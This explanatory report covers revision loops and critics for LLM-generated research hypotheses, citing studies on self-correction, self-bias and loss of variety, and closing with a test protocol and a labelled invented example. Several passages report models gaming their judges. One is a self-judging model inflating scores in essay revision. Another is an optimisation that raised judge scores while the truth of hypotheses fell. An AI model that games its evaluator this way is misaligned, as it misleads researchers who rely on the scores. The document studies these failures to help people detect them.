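The highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected quality is 0.35 × 1.54, or 0.54. Choosing by score is therefore better than choosing at random, which would give an average quality of 0. But the winner's score overstates its quality by one standard deviation on average, because a hypothesis can come first through the critic's errors as well as through merit.

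| Candidates | Correlation | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.51 | 0.88 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 0.60 is slightly higher than the best critics in *IdeaScientist* achieved with the average of two experts. Choosing from more candidates improves the winner but also increases how much its score overstates its quality.

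By this formula, choosing with a critic whose correlation is 0.35 gives 35% of the improvement that perfect choice would bring. Landesberg's results on chatbot answers fit this well. Among answers to the same prompt, five critics' scores had correlations with the reference scores ranging from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2. Choosing by Llama's scores gave 19% of the possible improvement, and choosing by GPT-5.2's gave 69%.

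Revision is a harder test of a critic than selection. Selection can only favour candidates that the critic already misjudges, whereas a reviser that reads the critic's comments can write new text that the critic misjudges. A correlation measured on first drafts may therefore not hold for later versions. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trains a model to generate research ideas, addresses this by testing its critic on 177 expert-labelled examples, including ideas written to exploit the reward. The final critic accepted no bad ideas in five runs. But the paper had tried more than 50 prompts on the same examples, so the critic would probably do worse on new ones.

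### The first experiments on self-revision

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, then criticise and rewrite it for up to four rounds. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, using blind human comparisons for some of them. Revision improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, with most of the gain in the early rounds. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

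In mathematics, revision raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions in mathematics and programming. The feedback located the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

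*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared self-correction with and without outside help. In one condition, the model reviewed its own answers for two rounds. In the other, the researchers stopped the loop once the model's answer matched the correct one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | First answer | Own feedback only | Correct answer stops the loop |
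|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the loop never changed a correct answer, so accuracy couldn't fall. When the models had only their own feedback, they often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

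Huang and colleagues found another problem in a task from *Self-Refine*, which was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words. *Self-Refine* reported that revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain apparently came from instructions that the model received only when it revised. A loop that revises hypotheses has the same fault if only the reviser sees the rubric.

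*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' scores for their own revisions with outside ratings. Six models revised translations, short texts and maths solutions over ten rounds. The study defined self-bias as a model's average score for its own output minus the true score. For translations from Yoruba, a graduate student rated 50 examples from the start and end of revision. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the student's ratings showed no measurable improvement.

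In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. After two revisions the mistake was still there and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to a perfect 0. The loop accepted only revisions that GPT-4 scored higher, and this rule itself caused some of the growth in bias. Revision did make the texts more fluent, and Xu and colleagues found that accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

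*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied 23 college application essays over five rounds of revision. The same model edited and judged each essay, and three human annotators rated every version without seeing its history. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the annotators' scores rose in its later versions.

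Much of GPT-3.5's score inflation depended on the conversation history. A second copy of the judge, shown one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchanges, gave scores close to the annotators'. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. Starting a new conversation for each scoring is therefore an easy precaution, though it can't correct mistakes that come from the model itself.

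### What still holds with newer models

Optimising for a critic is still a danger. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested this danger with hypotheses whose truth they could look up in two large tables of completed machine-learning experiments. One table, NAS-Bench-201, records the accuracy of thousands of small image-recognition networks. A typical hypothesis was that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a particular form.

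Claude Opus revised the instructions and procedure for generating hypotheses to raise the novelty and quality scores given by a judge, which was also Claude Opus. The scores rose for all three generating models on both tables, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46% to 68%. Some loss is natural when novelty is a target, because surprising claims are less often true. The result also comes from a single optimisation run, which revised the instructions rather than individual hypotheses. Still, a user who saw only the scores would have missed a large loss of accuracy.

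The evidence on self-correction is more mixed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared revision with repeated sampling, in which a model answers a maths question several times and the most common answer is used. When each method generated the same amount of text, two revision methods scored 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points below repeated sampling for a model with 7 billion parameters. These are small models, and repeated sampling doesn't transfer directly to hypotheses, because ten different hypotheses have no most common answer and a critic has to choose among them. When Mirzaei's models chose the best of their own eight answers, the smallest did clearly worse than when the most common answer was used, but the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well.

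Studies of larger models disagree about whether separate attempts beat successive ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that separate attempts did better on competition maths, including with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Just telling the models to answer again worked better than asking them to find and fix problems. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat separate attempts for models with 20 billion parameters or more, given equal limits on text. Part of that advantage may come from its voting rule, which gives more weight to answers the model is more certain of. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to refine answers varies substantially between models, so a laboratory can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

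None of these newer experiments repeats Xu and colleagues' round-by-round comparison with human scores, so it is unclear how fast self-bias grows in current models. The experiments also don't have blinded experts compare revised hypotheses with ones selected from several first drafts using the same amount of compute.

### When revision adds something

A loop is most likely to help when each round brings in information that the writer didn't have. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to train a small language model, and the system ran the proposals and returned the results. The paper compared this loop with choosing the best of the same number of independent ideas. The two methods were about level at the start, with 80 ideas each, but the loop was ahead from the next round onwards.

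Yang and Shi tested whether such feedback informs the model or only gives it more text to work with. GPT models that read the results of 100 cheap experiments before proposing hypotheses found more true hypotheses that other models had not expected than when the results were shuffled or withheld. But on one table, a cheaper request for 40 hypotheses did as well, and on the other, reading the results lowered the share of true hypotheses from 69% to 50%.

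Revision can also help without new evidence if the critic finds faults that the writer overlooked. Checking whether a hypothesis names an outcome is easier than inventing a good hypothesis. Separating writing from selection can have a similar effect. Yang and Shi had Claude Sonnet write 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate request, select ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. This raised the share of true hypotheses from 79% to 83%. It also increased the number of true hypotheses in excess of other models' predictions by 1.55 per run, compared with choosing ten at random from the same 30. The gain came mostly from about ten recurring hypotheses, and they found it for only one model and one table.

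Good first drafts may not need revision. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), which used experts' criticisms to guide the rewriting, recommends refining only answers whose estimated quality is too low for practical use.

### When more detail only looks like progress

Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, reports one of the clearest gains from revising research ideas. Refining every idea gave an average score of 6.39, compared with 3.88 for unrefined ones. None of the ideas selected without refinement passed the threshold for a strong idea. Judges from other model families also favoured the refined ideas in a check of 72 items.

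But the rubric rewarded ideas for naming a dataset, a baseline, a metric and similar details. Refinement added these details, so it was almost certain to raise scores. They help someone plan an experiment, but they don't show that the underlying idea improved. The failure of selection is also weak evidence for refinement, because the ranking method was poor. The ideas it chose averaged 2.74, lower than the first ideas the model wrote. In the main test, one small model with 3 billion parameters both wrote and scored the ideas.

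*HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, shows a similar pattern. Over 12 runs, its reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity rose by 2.1 points but novelty by only 0.3. The reviewer had also guided the revisions, so the overall gain isn't an independent measure of improvement, but the breakdown suggests that revision mainly improved the presentation.

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models each revise scientific ideas over 12 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no part in the writing, scored every turn. The instruction determined which quality improved. Asking for more novelty raised originality in the early turns but lowered feasibility over time. Asking for practicality brought Claude Sonnet 4 close to full marks for feasibility by turn 8.

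Length was a poor measure of new content. When asked for novelty, Llama 3.1 8B ended with a text more than 16 times as long as its first, but under 9% of the phrases in its last turn were new. Claude's text grew about fourfold, and 84% of its phrases were new. New phrases don't necessarily express new ideas. The models also saw only their previous version, which made repetition and drift more likely than if they had also been shown the original topic each time.

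### Loss of variety

A revision loop can improve each hypothesis and still leave a laboratory with a worse set to choose from. If the same critic asks for more mechanistic detail in every draft, ten different drafts may end up with the same popular pathway. In Zhang's test, refining every idea raised the share of near-duplicates from 2% to 24%. Refining a subset chosen for both promise and variety kept it to 17%. Part of the rise may be due to format, because the comparison software rates texts that fill in the same headings as more similar.

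Some models start with more varied hypotheses than others. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from models without built-in reasoning clustered closely, while those from reasoning models varied more. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that adding more agents may not solve the clustering.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured variety in more than 10,000 research proposals. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

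Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the n ideas' similarity matrix divided by n. Ten identical ideas have a Vendi score of 1, and ten completely different ones have a score of 10. Two ideas with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. When five experts compared sets of proposals, the set they judged more varied also had the higher Vendi score 87% of the time.

Simulated teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65 for variety, compared with 8.08 for teams of early-career researchers. The expert teams' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, 8.50 against 7.88, so a comparison based on quality alone would have favoured them. These results are only indirect evidence about critique-and-revise loops, because the teams held discussions instead. Ideas became more varied as a discussion went on, even though the finished proposals from separate discussions were alike.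 A laboratory should therefore compare final hypotheses from separate runs, not successive versions from one run.

### A protocol for testing a loop

A test needs several comparisons, because each rules out a different explanation for a higher score.

| Part of the test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Held-out judge from another model family | Only the loop's own critic sees the gain |
| Blinded experts on a sample | Both models make the same mistake |
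| Best of n drafts with the same compute | Extra computation explains the gain |
| First draft rewritten to the final length | Extra words explain the gain |
| Separate results for each dimension | One quality improved at the expense of another |
| Vendi score of hypotheses from separate runs | The loop keeps producing the same idea |

A held-out judge must take no part in designing the loop either. If a laboratory uses it to choose the number of rounds, it needs another judge for the final test. Even then, the judge can understate or overstate the gain. In the best-of-ten example, the winner's true quality was 0.54 standard deviations above average. Suppose the held-out judge's scores also correlate with quality at 0.35. If its errors are unrelated to the critic's, the winner's score from the judge will be only 0.19 standard deviations above the judge's average. If the judge and critic share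 so many errors that their scores correlate at 0.7, it will be 1.08 above.

Experts are therefore still needed, especially for verifiability. *Ideation Arena* (2026) found 60% to 73% agreement between 14 critics and active researchers' preferences on overall quality. Only three critics exceeded 60% on feasibility. The experts should rate the hypotheses blind, as when validating a critic, and no expert should see two versions of the same hypothesis. Pan and colleagues followed this rule with their essays.

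The best-of-n baseline should receive the same rubric and papers as the loop. Mirzaei counts all the text that a method generates, including critiques, but a hypothesis loop also reads a lot of retrieved literature, so total compute is a fairer measure. For BioDisco, Ke and colleagues' system, that includes up to three rounds of scoring, searching and rewriting. How the drafts are requested also matters. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) found that, in a simple path-finding task, separate requests produced only 11 different paths, while asking for several paths in one answer gave more variety.

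For the length control, a model pads the first draft to the final version's length without adding claims, as in the test for length bias described earlier. If the padded draft's score rises nearly as much as the revised version's, the critic is probably giving higher scores for length. A loop that searches for evidence also needs a control in which the reviser receives papers on a different topic.

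### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has 40 topics and a three-round revision loop that uses as much compute as writing and scoring ten drafts. For each topic it prepares four versions of the hypothesis: a first draft, the loop's final version, the one the critic picks from ten drafts, and the first draft padded to the length of the loop's version. Eight experts each rate one version per topic, so every version gets two ratings. The table shows invented figures for the average change from the first draft on the 0 to 3 rubric.

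| Dimension | Evaluator | Loop | Best of ten | Padded draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Loop's critic | +0.90 | +0.75 | +0.35 |
| Novelty | Held-out judge | +0.45 | +0.35 | +0.20 |
| Novelty | Experts | +0.20 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Verifiability | Loop's critic | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Verifiability | Held-out judge | −0.10 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Verifiability | Experts | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

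Relevance and significance barely changed for any evaluator.

The revision loop's hypotheses received the highest novelty scores from its own critic. The gain in the experts' scores was less than a quarter as large, and the experts rated the best of ten hypotheses about as highly as the loop's. Padding alone raised the critic's score by 0.35 points but did not raise the experts' scores.

For each of the 40 topics, the laboratory subtracts the expert rating of the best of ten from that of the loop. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of 0.8/√40, or 0.13. The average difference in novelty is −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.21, so either method could be slightly better. The average difference in verifiability is −0.50, with an interval from −0.76 to −0.24, so the loop's hypotheses are clearly harder to test.

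For five of the topics, the laboratory also runs each procedure ten times. The average Vendi score is 6.2 for the ten first drafts, 5.4 for the ten choices from separate sets of drafts, and 3.1 for the ten loop outputs. Ten runs of the loop therefore produce only about three distinct ideas.

Based on these results, the laboratory should write ten drafts and choose among them. It could also change the loop so that the reviser can remove claims, but it would then need to repeat the test on new topics.
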